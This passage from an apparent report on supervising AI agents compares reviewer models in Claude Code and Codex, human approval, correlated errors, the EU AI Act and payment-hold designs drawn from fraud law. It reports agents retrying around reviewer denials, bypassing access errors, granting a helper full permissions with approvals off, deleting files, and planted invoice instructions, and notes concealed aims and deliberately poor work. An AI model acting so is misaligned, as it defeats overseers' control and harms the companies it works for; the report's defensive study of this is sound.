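The two reviewers also receive different information. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the Codex reviewer can see the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, and can look up missing facts, though it rarely does. In the invoice example, the reviewer might notice that the account number differs from the one in the ledger. But it would also read the instruction planted in the invoice, which could mislead it. The Trajectory Labs test can't show which design is better because the agents differed so much.

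| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Skips review | Most reads and project edits; calls matching narrow allow rules | Actions permitted inside the sandbox |
| Tool results | Withheld from the reviewer | Shown where relevant |
| Limit on repeated blocks | 3 in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
| At the limit | Prompts return | The agent's current turn ends |
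| Misses on actions beyond the request | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
| False stops | 0.4% of ordinary calls | At most 0.9% of requests that users had approved |

The error rates in the table come from different tests, so they don't show that OpenAI's reviewer misses less. Both sets of rates may also be out of date. The reviewer that Trębacz and colleagues tested ran on GPT-5.4, which OpenAI scheduled for removal from Codex on August 31 for people who sign in through ChatGPT.

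OpenAI's limit of 10 denials in 50 reviews suits long jobs better than a fixed total. An agent that makes thousands of calls will eventually have 20 blocked by mistake, but 10 denials within 50 reviews suggest that something is wrong now. Ending the turn is also safer than asking the user, who may approve the action just so the job can continue.

Codex users can override a denial, but each override allows only one retry of the exact action that was denied. The reviewer checks the retry and can deny it again. This limited override suits a company better than a button that permits all similar actions.

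A reviewer is more useful if the agent follows its decisions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that starts just after Auto-review has denied a request. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the denial in 5% of runs, usually by retrying a similar command. The newer GPT-6 Astra never did. But when the obstacle was an ordinary access error or content restriction, Astra looked for a way around it in 19% of runs and Sol in 64%. The tests used different situations, but they suggest that a company shouldn't rely on a bare "access denied" message to stop an agent. The message should also tell the agent not to try to get the same result another way.

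None of this helps users who turn the protection off. OpenAI investigated a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleted files. These most commonly happened when the agent had full access to the machine, with neither a sandbox nor Auto-review, according to Thibault Sottiaux (quoted in Willison, 2026).

### What a person adds to the reviewer

Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers shows how much a person adds when a reviewer model is already checking every command, and the full breakdown is in the published totals.

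| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the person raises the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. To stop those six additional commands, the company would have to bring back all the prompts that the reviewer was meant to replace.

The testers also did worse on the commands that the reviewer missed, where the company needed them most. They rejected only 5.2% of those commands, compared with 14.6% of the ones the reviewer caught, probably because some commands looked harmless to both. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of six.

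This is good evidence against having a person approve a long series of commands as a second check, but it applies less well to a few important decisions. Unlike the testers, a finance director who sees three payments a week has the company's money to protect, and she can call the supplier for information that neither model has.

The reviewer's most common mistake is to assume consent that the user never gave. The user knows what she meant, so asking her a direct question, such as "Did you want me to delete the shared copies too?", could catch errors that even a better model might make.

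### When agent and reviewer make the same mistake

A second model adds less protection if it tends to fail on the same actions as the first. Suppose an agent proposes one harmful action in every 1,000. If the reviewer misses 17% of these at random, about one in 5,900 proposed actions is harmful and goes ahead. If the reviewer accepts every action that the agent wrongly considered safe, the rate stays at one in 1,000.

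An agent and its reviewer can make the same mistake because they were trained similarly. Claude models review Claude's actions, and if the usual reviewer is unavailable, Claude Code may use the same model that is doing the work. If the agent wrongly reads a phrase as permission, the reviewer may misread it the same way.

The agent and the reviewer can also lack the same fact. If a live database has a name that suggests a test copy, the agent may propose to delete it, and the reviewer may approve because it also has only the name. A label from the company's own records showing that the database holds customer data would probably help, but a more capable reviewer without that label might still approve the deletion.

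A model that conceals its aims is a harder problem. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review isn't a defense against this, because such a model can make a harmful request look ordinary. A reviewer that judges actions can still stop an obviously destructive command, whatever the agent's reasons. It is much less likely to recognize deliberately poor work, which can look like an honest mistake.

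A reviewer model from another developer may share fewer of the agent's mistakes, but it can still share some, and both models may lack the same facts. Fixed rules are more dependable when the company can state the limit exactly.

A company can measure how much the reviewer's errors overlap with the agent's by collecting actions that the agent wrongly proposed and counting how many the reviewer approves. Invented attacks alone aren't enough, because the reviewer may recognize those more easily than the agent's own mistakes. The collection should also include errors that people discovered later from their effects, because a set of only the actions someone stopped would leave out the ones people missed.

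### Keeping people for high-stakes decisions

Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In March it described auto mode as mainly for people who would otherwise skip permission checks, and said switching to it could be a step backward for someone who examines every action carefully.

The case for having a person check a payment grows with the possible loss. Suppose one in 50 requests to change a supplier's account is fraudulent, and a reviewing model with the relevant facts misses 17% of the frauds. The expected loss on a £4,200 payment is about £14, so a ten-minute phone call may barely be worthwhile. On a £420,000 payment it is about £1,400, which clearly justifies the call. If the model can't see the account on record, its miss rate could be close to 100%, and even the smaller payment would justify a call.

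Changes to the oversight itself should also go to a person. In OpenAI's simulated tests, an employee asked GPT-6 Astra to set up a helper that would run every hour and repair failing code checks. Astra gave the helper every available permission across three connected systems and turned off approval for individual actions. One mistaken approval of such a setup could let all the helper's later actions run without review.

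Software should determine when to involve the person. In Claude Code, an "ask" rule forces an approval prompt even in auto mode, but a rule that matches the beginning of a command can miss the same command written another way. A company needs to check the full command or, preferably, put the check on the tool that carries out the action.

Agents can also be instructed to pause for approval themselves. In OpenAI's deliberately difficult office tests, such a policy cut unauthorized transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 6.8% to 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra. These instructions are worth having, but an agent that has misunderstood its task may not realize it should ask.

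### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for problems, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The oversight measures must suit the system's risk, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

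The article applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. It usually won't cover an agent that writes ordinary code or pays supplier invoices, but it could if the company used that agent to rank job applicants.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people usually have to verify a match before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, an automated reviewer can handle routine calls, but it can't be the only oversight, because the Act requires human oversight. Asking people to approve every command may not be enough either, since their oversight is hard to call effective if they stop only one dangerous command in seven.

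The Act originally set these duties to begin on August 2, 2026 for most high-risk uses and on August 2, 2027 for AI in certain regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, respectively. A company with a high-risk system should check which dates are now in force before settling the design.

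## Setting holds and delays

A finance director who calls a supplier to check a suspicious payment can stop it only if the money is still in the account. Software therefore has to hold the payment while she checks, and the designer has to decide how long the hold lasts and what happens if she never responds. Banks and lawmakers have set such limits for years but have seldom measured the effects of these delays.

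### What waiting can achieve

A delay only postpones harm unless something changes in the meantime. New evidence may arrive, such as another victim's report of the same account. Someone may consult a third party, such as the printing firm. A customer rushed by a scammer may calm down and reconsider, or a user may notice a mistake and cancel.

Some scams last much longer than any practical delay. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, reports that victims of romance scams can make an average of 9.7 payments before they realize they are being scammed. Pausing each payment would probably achieve little by itself, because victims still trust the scammer when the pause ends. They are more likely to stop if someone from the bank talks to them during the pause.

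An agent gains even less from waiting than a bank customer does, because it has no panic that could wear off. A planted instruction stays in the text the model is working from, so the agent will probably propose the same action two hours later. The pause has to bring in evidence or a person from outside the task.

Suppose the agent makes payments day and night, and the bookkeeper checks the list of pending payments once a day. With a two-hour delay, she would see only about one payment in 12 before it goes out. She would see every payment on working days if the delay were 24 hours, but she would still have to spot the wrong account number. Sending her a notice when the delay starts would probably help more than making the delay longer.

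### After the money has gone

Victims of UK scams often get their money back, but mostly from payment firms rather than the criminals. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that firms repaid 88% of the money lost in reimbursable scams between October 2024 and March 2026. As noted earlier, the sending firms recovered only 16% of the value of such claims. Frontier Economics adds that they recovered at least some of the money in 28% of claims.

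At the 16% rate, a £4,200 payment would yield about £670 on average, and usually nothing. Reimbursement protects the victim, but the criminal still has the money. Many of an agent's other actions don't even have an equivalent of reimbursement. For example, returning a confidential ledger doesn't compensate a company if a stranger has already read it.

American financial firms had the same difficulty. They already had to report suspicious withdrawals by older clients to the US Treasury, but this did little to limit losses because the money was often gone before anyone investigated. From 2016, many states gave firms the power to stop these withdrawals before the money left.

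### Evidence from American hold laws

In January 2016, the North American Securities Administrators Association, whose members include the state securities regulators, approved a model law that gave brokers and investment advisers two new powers when they suspect that someone is exploiting an older client. They can delay a withdrawal for a maximum of 15 to 25 days, and they can discuss their concerns with a trusted contact, such as a relative the client has named, which strict privacy rules had previously made difficult. Firms don't have to use either power, and the law doesn't reward them for acting or punish them for not acting.

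Thirty states had adopted similar provisions by the end of 2020, on different dates. Carlin, Umar and Yi (2023), in *Deputizing financial institutions to fight elder abuse*, used the differences in timing to estimate the laws' effect. Their method, staggered difference-in-differences, compares the change in a state after it adopts the law with the change over the same months in states without one. Suppose reports of abuse fall from 10 to 9.8 per county a month in an adopting state and rise from 10 to 10.1 elsewhere. The estimated effect is a fall of 0.3, because reports in the adopting state would presumably also have risen by 0.1 without the law.

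Because the laws took effect at different times, coincidence is a less likely explanation. A national advertising campaign against scams, for example, would affect all states in the same month. But the method works only if reports in the adopting states would have changed in the same way as in the others without the laws. Carlin and colleagues tested this in an August 2022 draft and found that neither earlier abuse nor the size of the older population predicted when a state adopted the law. These checks can't rule out that some states introduced the law together with other measures against elder abuse.

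In the published version, Carlin and colleagues found that financial professionals reported less abuse to the Treasury after states adopted the laws. Separate FBI data also showed fewer financial crimes against older people. The effect was stronger where older people were more isolated.

The direction of the effect is better established than its size, which varied between drafts. *Deputization*, the 2020 draft by Carlin, Umar and Yi, estimated a 4% to 6% fall in suspected cases. The August 2022 draft put the fall at 3% of a standard deviation in the first year and 7% by the second. A standard deviation measures how much the monthly counts vary, so this doesn't mean that abuse fell by 7%. A version of the paper for a 2022 conference put the fall at about 0.3 cases per county a month by the second year and 0.6 by the fourth.

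A fall in reports alone could be misleading. If an adviser rings a client's daughter and learns that a large withdrawal is for a new roof, the adviser may no longer need to file a report, so reports can fall even if the amount of abuse hasn't changed. Such calls wouldn't reduce the crimes that local police record, which appear in the FBI data. Those crimes fell too, which makes it more likely that the laws prevented some abuse.

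The study can't show how much of that came from the holds, because the states granted the powers to hold money and to contact a trusted person together. The head of Alabama's securities division told the researchers that firms handle nine out of ten cases by contacting the trusted person, and keep the power to halt a withdrawal in reserve. If other states are similar, most of the benefit may come from the conversation. The hold could still help by giving the firm time for that conversation, or by deterring relatives from trying to take the money. Bole (2025), in a summary for Boston College, where one of the researchers works, reports that financial professionals added to the deterrent effect by telling family members about the laws.

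The deterrent may not carry over to agents. The August 2022 draft cites a sample of 1,051 American cases, of which 36% involved family members and 25% involved caregivers. Family members and caregivers may well hear about a new protection on the account. But a stranger who plants the same instruction in thousands of invoices loses almost nothing if one company stops the payment.

The laws also seemed to work better through investment advisers than through brokers. The 2020 draft attributes this to advisers usually having closer working relationships with their clients. Another possible reason is that the state laws changed less for brokers, because a separate rule from their own regulator gave them similar powers. If relationships are the reason, a company should send questions about a supplier to the employee who deals with that supplier, even if a central security team is easier to reach.

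### How banks use their powers

The laws in that study cover brokers and advisers, but about half the states also had hold laws for banks by January 2025. The ABA Foundation, the American Bankers Association's charitable arm, surveyed 158 banks in the autumn of 2024 for *State ‘Hold’ Laws and Elder Financial Exploitation Prevention*. Half of those that answered in states with such laws (42 banks) had used them.

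Of the 42, 18 said the law had been useful in preventing exploitation, and 14 said it was too early to tell. One New Hampshire bank credited its state's law with helping to save a customer $30,000. These are the banks' own opinions, and the survey did not compare customers whose payments were held with similar customers whose payments went ahead. The banks also have an interest in keeping the laws, which protect them from lawsuits when they hold a payment in good faith. The survey is therefore better evidence of how banks use holds than of how much fraud the holds prevent.

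Banks disagree about how long a hold should last. Nearly a fifth of the 42 banks usually hold a payment for five days, while others use longer or shorter periods or decide case by case. More than half want their state to allow longer holds, most often 30 days. An employee of a bank in Montana, where the law allows 15 days, acknowledged that this is a long time to restrict someone's access to money but said that investigations can take a long time too.

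Nearly half the banks using these laws contact a customer's trusted person. They also use the hold to involve the police or adult protective services (the state agencies that investigate abuse of vulnerable adults) and to talk the customer out of the payment. One respondent said the law can be very effective when the customer understands and agrees that someone is defrauding them. A customer who doesn't agree may wait for the hold to end.

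### The British limit of four business days

Britain allows much less time. HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) has let banks hold suspicious payments since October 30, 2024, under the conditions described earlier. It covers authorised sterling payments within the UK, except those the recipient initiates, such as many card payments.

Politicians usually describe the power as a 72-hour delay, which can be misleading. HM Treasury explains that the new power adds up to 72 hours to the normal deadline for a payment to arrive, which is the end of the next business day. The legal limit is the end of the fourth business day after the bank receives the order. A bank can therefore hold a payment ordered on a Thursday until the end of the following Wednesday, six days later.

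The FCA expects held money to stay in the payer's account, where it can earn interest but the payer can't spend it. The bank must also cover any interest and charges that the hold directly causes, such as a late-payment fee, even if it ends up refusing the payment. It doesn't have to compensate the payer for a missed investment.

Firms asked the FCA what to do if they were still suspicious on the fourth day but had found nothing more. The FCA replied that a hold doesn't change the terms on which a bank can refuse a payment. The bank therefore has to choose between paying and refusing, even if it has learned nothing since the first day.

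Nobody has published a measurement of what this power achieves. In June 2026, a minister was asked in a parliamentary question how often banks had used it in 2025 and how much fraud they had interrupted. The minister replied that the Treasury discusses the effectiveness of its policies with the FCA but doesn't collect data on it (Parallel Parliament, *Payments*, 2026). The FCA said in 2024 that it would gather information from firms, so it may have unpublished figures.

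Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of the PSR’s APP scam policies* (2026), which presents the results of the evaluation of Britain's scam policies, lists the legislation on delayed payments as out of scope. Scam losses fell after October 2024, but banks also became liable for reimbursing victims that month, so the fall alone doesn't show how much the holds contributed. One firm told Frontier Economics that after it introduced holds for higher-risk payments, its losses were around 50% lower than it had forecast, but it had also added new detection models, clearer warnings and better monitoring of incoming payments.

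### Singapore, Australia and Malaysia

Singapore lets the police overrule a customer who insists on paying. Under its Protection from Scams Act, which parliament passed in January 2025, officers can order banks to restrict the account of someone they reasonably believe is about to send money to a scammer. An order lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it. This deals with victims who have ignored every warning, but it requires an authority that can investigate quickly and whom people trust with their bank accounts.

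Singapore had already built some of the necessary cooperation. Its Anti-Scam Centre began in 2019 by sharing information between the police and three large banks, according to *Authorised Payment Fraud* (Jones, Kraft and Subramaniam, 2026), a policy guide from the Royal United Services Institute in London. Malaysia later launched a National Fraud Portal that combines data from financial firms and the police. Such systems can make a hold more useful because a bank can learn within hours that other victims have reported the receiving account.

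In the 2023 Scam-Safe Accord, Australian banks agreed among themselves to introduce more warnings and payment delays. We can't tell from national totals what these delays or Singapore's police orders achieved, because both countries introduced several other anti-scam measures at around the same time. Jones and colleagues warn that delays can harm legitimate users and say governments need to monitor this.

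### Setting time limits for an agent

The American study is the most useful evidence for a company designing holds for an agent. It supports a hold that someone uses to make a call, and gives much less support to a fixed delay during which nobody does anything. The company can't copy a bank's time limit directly, because the right length depends on how quickly someone can check the particular action.

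The table gives starting points for four actions. The lengths are judgments, and a company should adjust them once it knows how long its own checks take.

| Proposed action | Wait | Who receives the notice | If nobody answers | How long an approval lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a price notice to 3,000 customers | Delay of 30 minutes | The person who asked for it | The email goes out | No approval needed |
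| Pay a new account | Hold until the end of the fourth business day | The bookkeeper, then the finance director | The payment fails | Until the end of that day, for one payment |
| Delete a database | Hold for two business days, then seven days offline | The person who asked and the database's owner | The database stays | One hour, to take that database offline |
| Give the agent wider permissions | Hold for one business day | An administrator who didn't ask for the change | The permissions stay as they are | 15 minutes, for that change |

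A hold should last long enough for the software to reach the person who can answer the question. If that person works office hours, the software should count business days, because a 24-hour hold that starts on Friday evening would end on Saturday evening, before anyone has seen it. The software should also release the action as soon as someone has settled the question, as the FCA requires of banks, because waiting longer would only delay a legitimate payment.

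The best length for a delay depends on how quickly users notice mistakes. Suppose one price notice in 200 contains an error that would cost the company £5,000, an average expected loss of £25 per notice. The employee would notice 38% of errors within half an hour, 52% within an hour and 59% within two hours, and each hour of waiting costs £10. A half-hour delay prevents £9.50 of expected loss and costs £5, for a net benefit of £4.50. A one-hour delay prevents £13 and costs £10, so the net benefit falls to £3. A two-hour delay prevents £14.75 but costs £20, which is worse for the company than sending the notice immediately.

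#### Who receives the notice

British banks must notify the payer of a hold by the end of the next business day. An agent's software can notify the employee within seconds. The notice should give the reason for the hold and name someone the employee can speak to, since a person with a legitimate and urgent payment needs a quick way to get it released.

The approval request should reach people through a channel the agent can't use. The agent in the invoice example has access to the company's mailbox. If the software emails an approval link there, the agent could open the link itself, or a planted instruction could make it delete the message. The bookkeeper should approve the payment in a separate system, with a login the agent doesn't have.

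The person who made the request isn't always the right one to ask, since that person may be the employee who forges invoices. British banks shouldn't notify a payer they have come to suspect, and American firms needn't call a trusted contact who may be the one taking the money. A company should therefore choose a second person in advance for each kind of action, and notify only that person when it suspects the employee who made the request. This gives the company some protection if the model should have refused the request but didn't.

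#### If nobody answers

A designer has to decide what happens if nobody responds by the deadline. An action on hold should normally be refused, because the software stopped it over a specific doubt that nobody has resolved. Sending a second notice to someone else well before the deadline makes it less likely that a legitimate action fails because one person is on holiday.

Blocking an action is sometimes more dangerous than allowing it. If an agent proposes to lock an account that an intruder is using, rejecting the action because no one responded within two days would leave the intruder inside. Urgent actions that are easy to reverse should go ahead at once, with a notice to someone who can undo them.

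If a hold ends without an answer, the agent shouldn't be able to start a new one by repeating the proposal. Otherwise it could keep sending requests until someone approved one just to make them stop. The software should accept another request only if a person reopens the proposal or new evidence arrives.

#### When an approval expires

Each action needs one time limit on how long the request waits for an answer and another on how long the answer remains valid. The second limit is especially important when software can keep a request open for months. A manager might approve deleting an unused database on Monday, and by Thursday a colleague might have started storing customer orders in it.

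An approval should cover one action with fixed details, and expire after a set time or when any of those details change. The software should check again just before it acts. If the finance director has approved a payment and the bank then reports the receiving account as suspicious, the software should ask her again, because she made her decision without that information.

A successful payment shouldn't make a new account trusted either. If it did, an attacker could have the agent first send £5, which might pass as too small to matter, and then send £4,200 to the same account, which now looks familiar. The account should count as new until someone has confirmed it with the supplier.

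### Example: deleting a database

Suppose that on Friday afternoon a developer asks an agent to clear out old test systems. At 16:40 the agent proposes to delete a database called `orders-test-2`. A deletion can finish in seconds (the one at PocketOS took nine), so the software has to stop the call before it runs.

The software first checks evidence other than the database's name: when someone last added data, which programs are connected, and whether a recent backup exists somewhere the agent can't reach. If customers' orders are still arriving, it blocks the deletion immediately instead of holding it until Monday, and tells the developer why.

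Suppose instead that nobody has added data for three months. At 16:41 the software notifies the developer and the owner listed in the company's records. The developer could approve at once, but she may have made the same assumption as the agent, so the software waits for the owner. He doesn't see the notice until Monday. If he hasn't answered by the end of Tuesday, the request expires and the company pays for a little more storage.

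He approves on Monday at 10:00, and his approval lasts one hour. Within that hour, the software repeats its checks, makes a new backup, tests that it can restore the data, and takes the database offline without deleting it. A seven-day delay then begins.

This delay produces new evidence of whether anyone still uses the database. If the accounting department uses it only for a weekly report, the report will fail and someone will complain. The software can then bring the database back within minutes. If nobody complains and no program tries to connect, the software deletes the database the following Monday at 10:00 but keeps the backup. Seven days would be too short for a system that people use only at the end of each quarter, so the owner should be able to choose a longer period when he approves.

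Taking a database offline can itself do damage, so the evidence and the owner's approval have to come first. The agent should have no access to the backup or the program that performs the final deletion.

### Example: paying a new account

The invoice from the printing firm asks for £4,200 and gives a new account number. The agent proposes the payment on a Thursday, and the software uses the British limit of four business days.

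| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Thursday 15:00 | The software holds the payment, sets aside £4,200 of the month's budget and prevents the agent from marking the bill as paid. |
| Thursday 15:01 | The bookkeeper receives a notice in the payment system. It shows the old and new account numbers and the firm's phone number from the ledger. |
| Thursday 15:20 | She rings the firm, but nobody answers. She keeps the payment on hold. |
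| Friday 15:00 | The software notifies the finance director that the question is still open. |
| Monday 10:15 | The bookkeeper rings again and reaches the firm's accounts department. |
| Wednesday 17:00 | If she still hadn't reached anyone, the request would expire and the bill would remain unpaid. |

If the firm confirms the new account on Monday, the bookkeeper records whom she spoke to and the finance director approves the payment, which the software then sends immediately. The director's approval covers £4,200 to that account and expires at 17:00, so the agent can't use it for a second invoice or a larger amount.

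If the firm says that its account hasn't changed, the bookkeeper cancels the payment and stops the agent's whole task, because the invoice may contain other instructions that the agent has already read. She should then check whether the company has paid the false account before and whether the agent has done anything else since opening the invoice. The software should block payments to the account by all the company's agents, because the attacker may have sent them the same invoice.

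The company can shorten its holds by recording why it placed each one, how long it lasted and how it ended, much as the FCA asks banks to do. If the first phone call exposes nearly every fraudulent account, calling sooner helps more than holding payments longer. The company should also consider invoices' due dates, because its bank may hold a payment for up to another four business days after the company releases it. A check that starts on the due date could therefore make even a legitimate payment more than a week late.

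## Measuring whether losses fall, and deciding who pays for misses

A company that has added prompts, reviewers and holds needs to know whether its losses have fallen, and someone has to pay for the losses from harmful actions that still get through. Britain offers the best evidence on both because it changed who pays for scam losses and then commissioned a study of the results.

Since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of APP scams, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending firm normally has five business days to repay the victim, and the receiving firm bears half the cost. Before that, many large banks followed a voluntary code under which the sending bank often paid and the receiving bank generally paid nothing. In 2023, banks that had signed the code repaid 68% of their customers' losses, compared with 17% at other firms.

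In its July 2026 evaluation for the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), Frontier Economics estimated that monthly scam losses were about 21% lower than in 2023, a reduction of £73m a year. The rules added £44m to £56m a year to firms' costs, mostly for detecting and preventing fraud. That leaves a net benefit of £17m to £29m a year.

The surplus depends on what is counted. A wider calculation adds £18m for scams that victims hadn't yet reported. It also subtracts £39m in case the rules caused all the recent growth in scams that send money abroad, which the rules don't cover. The result then ranges from a loss of £4m to a gain of £8m.

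### How the evaluation counted scams

Frontier Economics used data from 19 firms that handle 95% of Faster Payments. It compared April–December 2023 with the period from October 2024 onwards, and treated the nine months in between as a transition because firms were already preparing for the rules.

It assigned each scam to the month the victim paid, and counted the loss only if the victim reported it within six months. Without that limit, 2023 would look worse simply because victims had had longer to discover the older scams. The limit captures about 80% of the losses victims have reported from 2023.

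Losses peak every summer, and the 2023 months include the whole peak, so a simple comparison of averages would exaggerate the fall. Adjusting for the season reduces the estimated monthly fall from about £7.7m to £6.1m. Starting the transition three months earlier or later gives £7.0m or £5.5m respectively, so the finding that losses fell doesn't depend on one choice of dates.

The end date is less clear. According to the reports, the data run to September 2025 and firms supplied them between December and February, so victims of a September scam would have had less than six months to report it. According to slides from Frontier Economics, the comparison ends in June 2025, which would avoid this problem. If the estimate includes July to September, it probably overstates the fall a little.

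The number of scam payments fell by only 12% on average, and by June 2025 it had risen above its 2023 peak. The increase came mainly from low-value scams, and some victims were also making more payments per scam. Anyone who tracked only this number in mid-2025 would have concluded that the policy was failing, so an operator needs to track both the number of incidents and the money lost.

### Why the banks' figures rose

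UK Finance (2026) reported that APP scam losses rose by 19% in 2025. It counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, which can be long after the payment. Suppose someone sends money to a fake investment fund in March 2024 and discovers the fraud in September 2025. UK Finance includes the loss in its 2025 figures. Frontier Economics assigns it to 2024 but leaves it out of the comparison because the victim took more than six months to report it.

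Investment scams are especially slow to surface, taking about 18 months on average in a sample of 594 cases from a company that handles claims. Seers (2026) reported for Reuters that losses to these scams reached a record £221.5m in 2025. Many of the payments behind those losses probably predate the rules.

But investment scams don't explain the whole difference. When Frontier Economics left them out, UK Finance's figures still rose by 21% between the second halves of 2023 and 2025. Frontier Economics' own data rose by 20% when it dated scams by when they were claimed. The 20% figure may be too high, because Frontier Economics had no data for October to December 2025 and assumed those months would match July to September, which include the summer peak.

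Criminals may also have moved towards slower scams, such as romance fraud. The six-month limit would then exclude a larger share of losses in 2025 than in 2023 and show a fall that hadn't happened. For this to explain the entire 21% fall, the share of losses reported within six months would have had to drop from 80% to about 63%. Such a large drop seems unlikely, and losses to quickly discovered scams probably did fall. We won't know whether total losses fell until victims have had time to report the slower scams.

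Both organisations have a stake in the answer. The PSR commissioned an evaluation of its own rules, and UK Finance represents the banks that pay the refunds and wants technology companies to take more responsibility.

### Did the rules cause the fall?

The rules applied to every firm at once, so there was no control group like the states without hold laws in the American study. In the same month, Britain also gave banks longer to hold suspicious payments and extended name-checking to more firms.

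Losses were already falling, too. Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP scam performance data released by PSR* puts them at £145m in the first half of 2024, 18% less than a year earlier. Firms may have been preparing for the rules, or there may have been some other reason. Nine months of earlier data are too few to tell. But Frontier Economics thinks scams would probably have grown without the rules, in which case the rules prevented more than £73m of losses a year.

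The main statistical argument for crediting the rules is that the firms with the worst records improved most. The table shows how scam losses changed as a share of the money each firm handled.

| | Five firms with the highest rates in 2023 | Five firms with the lowest rates in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scam money received | Fell by 52% to 94% | Fell by 23% at most; some didn't fall |
| Scam money sent | Fell by 43% to 88% | Between a 36% fall and a 64% rise |

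The worst firms faced the largest bills under the new rules, so they had the most reason to act. But extreme values tend to move back towards the average even if nobody acts, an effect called regression to the mean. Suppose every firm has an underlying rate of £100 lost per £1m, and luck moves each year's figure to somewhere between £50 and £150. On average, a firm at £150 this year will fall by a third to £100 next year, and a firm at £50 will double to £100. The worst firms would appear to improve most although none of them had changed.

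This could explain part of the pattern. Frontier Economics warns that firms' rates "can be volatile", particularly at small firms and those with a few large frauds. It also used the same months of 2023 to rank the firms and to measure their starting rates, so a firm that was unlucky in those months was bound to look bad at first and much improved later. Using one part of 2023 for the ranking and another for the starting rates would have reduced this problem.

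Scam money received fell as a share of payments at 17 of 19 firms, and the other two showed no clear trend. Luck is a poor explanation for the overall fall, because it should raise some firms' rates and lower others'. Almost every firm was newly liable for scam money it received, so liability may have contributed to the fall.

The results for money sent fit less well. Firms outside the voluntary code took on the most new liability for these payments, so they should have improved most consistently. Five of the eight improved, but three got worse. Of the 11 firms that had followed the code, eight improved and none clearly got worse. These groups are too small to settle the question. The rules probably contributed to the fall, but nobody can say how much of the £73m they account for.

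### What firms did once they had to pay

The interviews give better evidence of how liability works. One firm outside the code calculated that its scam losses could rise to £15m or £20m a year. Its chief executive led a review that produced new detection models, holds and clearer warnings, and the firm called the potential cost "the main driver behind the investment". A large bank that had followed the code said its plans for outgoing payments hadn't changed, but sharing the cost had strengthened the case for finding accounts that receive stolen money.

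Such statements are fairly credible, because a bank would look better if it said it had acted only to protect customers. Many firms also gave protecting customers as a reason.

Publicity had much less effect. The PSR began publishing scam figures for the 14 largest banking groups in October 2023, but most interviewees discussed them only when prompted. Banks with poor results didn't clearly lose more customers. This suggests that an agent's operator may achieve little by showing errors on a dashboard if another department pays for them.

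Suppose a check costs £50,000 a year and prevents £73,000 of losses. A firm that bears all of the losses gains £23,000 by buying it. A firm that bears half saves only £36,500, so it would lose £13,500 on a check that is worthwhile overall, and a firm that bears none has no financial reason to buy it. Splitting the losses between two firms therefore gives each a reason to prevent them, but a weaker one than if it bore them all.

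The evaluation measured several changes together, so it can't isolate the effect of payment friction. Frontier Economics roughly classified the answers from 23 firms and found that 20 had increased their in-house monitoring, about 15 had changed their warnings, about 12 had more contact with customers, and eight had added holds or pauses. Firms also screened new account holders more carefully and froze suspicious accounts, which the person making a payment would never notice. Any of these measures could have produced much of the fall.

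Liability seems to have made firms more willing to slow payments. Six of the 12 firms outside the code introduced or changed payment delays, compared with two of the 11 that had followed it. These figures don't show whether the delays worked.

Results from single firms are suggestive at best. One bank's app now shows customers whether the bank is really calling them. The bank says that this feature and new detection rules contributed to a fall of more than 70% in reports of criminals impersonating it. Another firm roughly tripled its weekly alerts, and the value of the fraud it prevented nearly tripled too. The value prevented per alert therefore stayed about the same, which suggests that the firm found more fraud by checking more payments and got little better at choosing which ones to check.

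### When a warning protects the bank

Liability encourages a firm to build better stops only if the firm can't pass the loss back to the customer. A firm can use a warning to pass the loss back. Which?'s *Banks denying refunds to scam victims who ignore new warnings* describes a woman who lost almost £33,000 in August 2019 after she called the number in a text that appeared among genuine messages from her bank, Lloyds. She noticed a fraud warning when she made the first payment, but the criminal on the phone explained it away.

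Lloyds refused to refund the customer, partly because she had made the payment despite "specific warnings". Under the voluntary code then in force, banks were expected to give effective warnings and customers were expected not to ignore them.

Such a rule rewards a bank for showing warnings whether or not they work. The bank can refuse more refunds by showing warnings more often, although the banking-app experiment suggests that people pay less attention to warnings they see repeatedly.

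The new rules make this much harder. A firm can refuse a refund for lack of care only if the customer was grossly negligent and no vulnerability materially affected their ability to avoid the scam. In the first year, firms rejected about 3% of claims by value on this ground. The firms that used it most often did so because the customer hadn't answered questions about the claim, rather than because they had ignored a warning.

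Firms still differ in how they treat claims. One firm rejected 28% of claims by value for lack of care by the customer, while most larger firms rejected less than 1% or none. Ramsey's *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* reports that the regulator plans to consult on making decisions more consistent, and the PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules the consultation for December.

Some firms fear that guaranteed refunds make customers careless. One told Frontier Economics that the incentive to be careful "has been taken away", though it couldn't prove that this had increased losses. The share of claims from repeat claimants was rising, but the rise began before the refund rules and didn't speed up after them. This is only weak evidence that refunds don't make customers careless, because just 24% of consumers knew about the rules in January 2025, and people who don't know about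 a refund are unlikely to become careless because of it.

With agents, a click on "approve" could shift blame just as the bank warning did. In Anthropic's study, testers approved 86% of dangerous commands. A contract that made users responsible for everything they approved would put most of the losses on people whom the company should expect to often miss the danger. It would be fairer to hold the bookkeeper responsible only if the prompt showed her the specific problem, such as the changed account number, and gave her enough time and a practical way to check it.

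### Who pays when an agent makes a mistake

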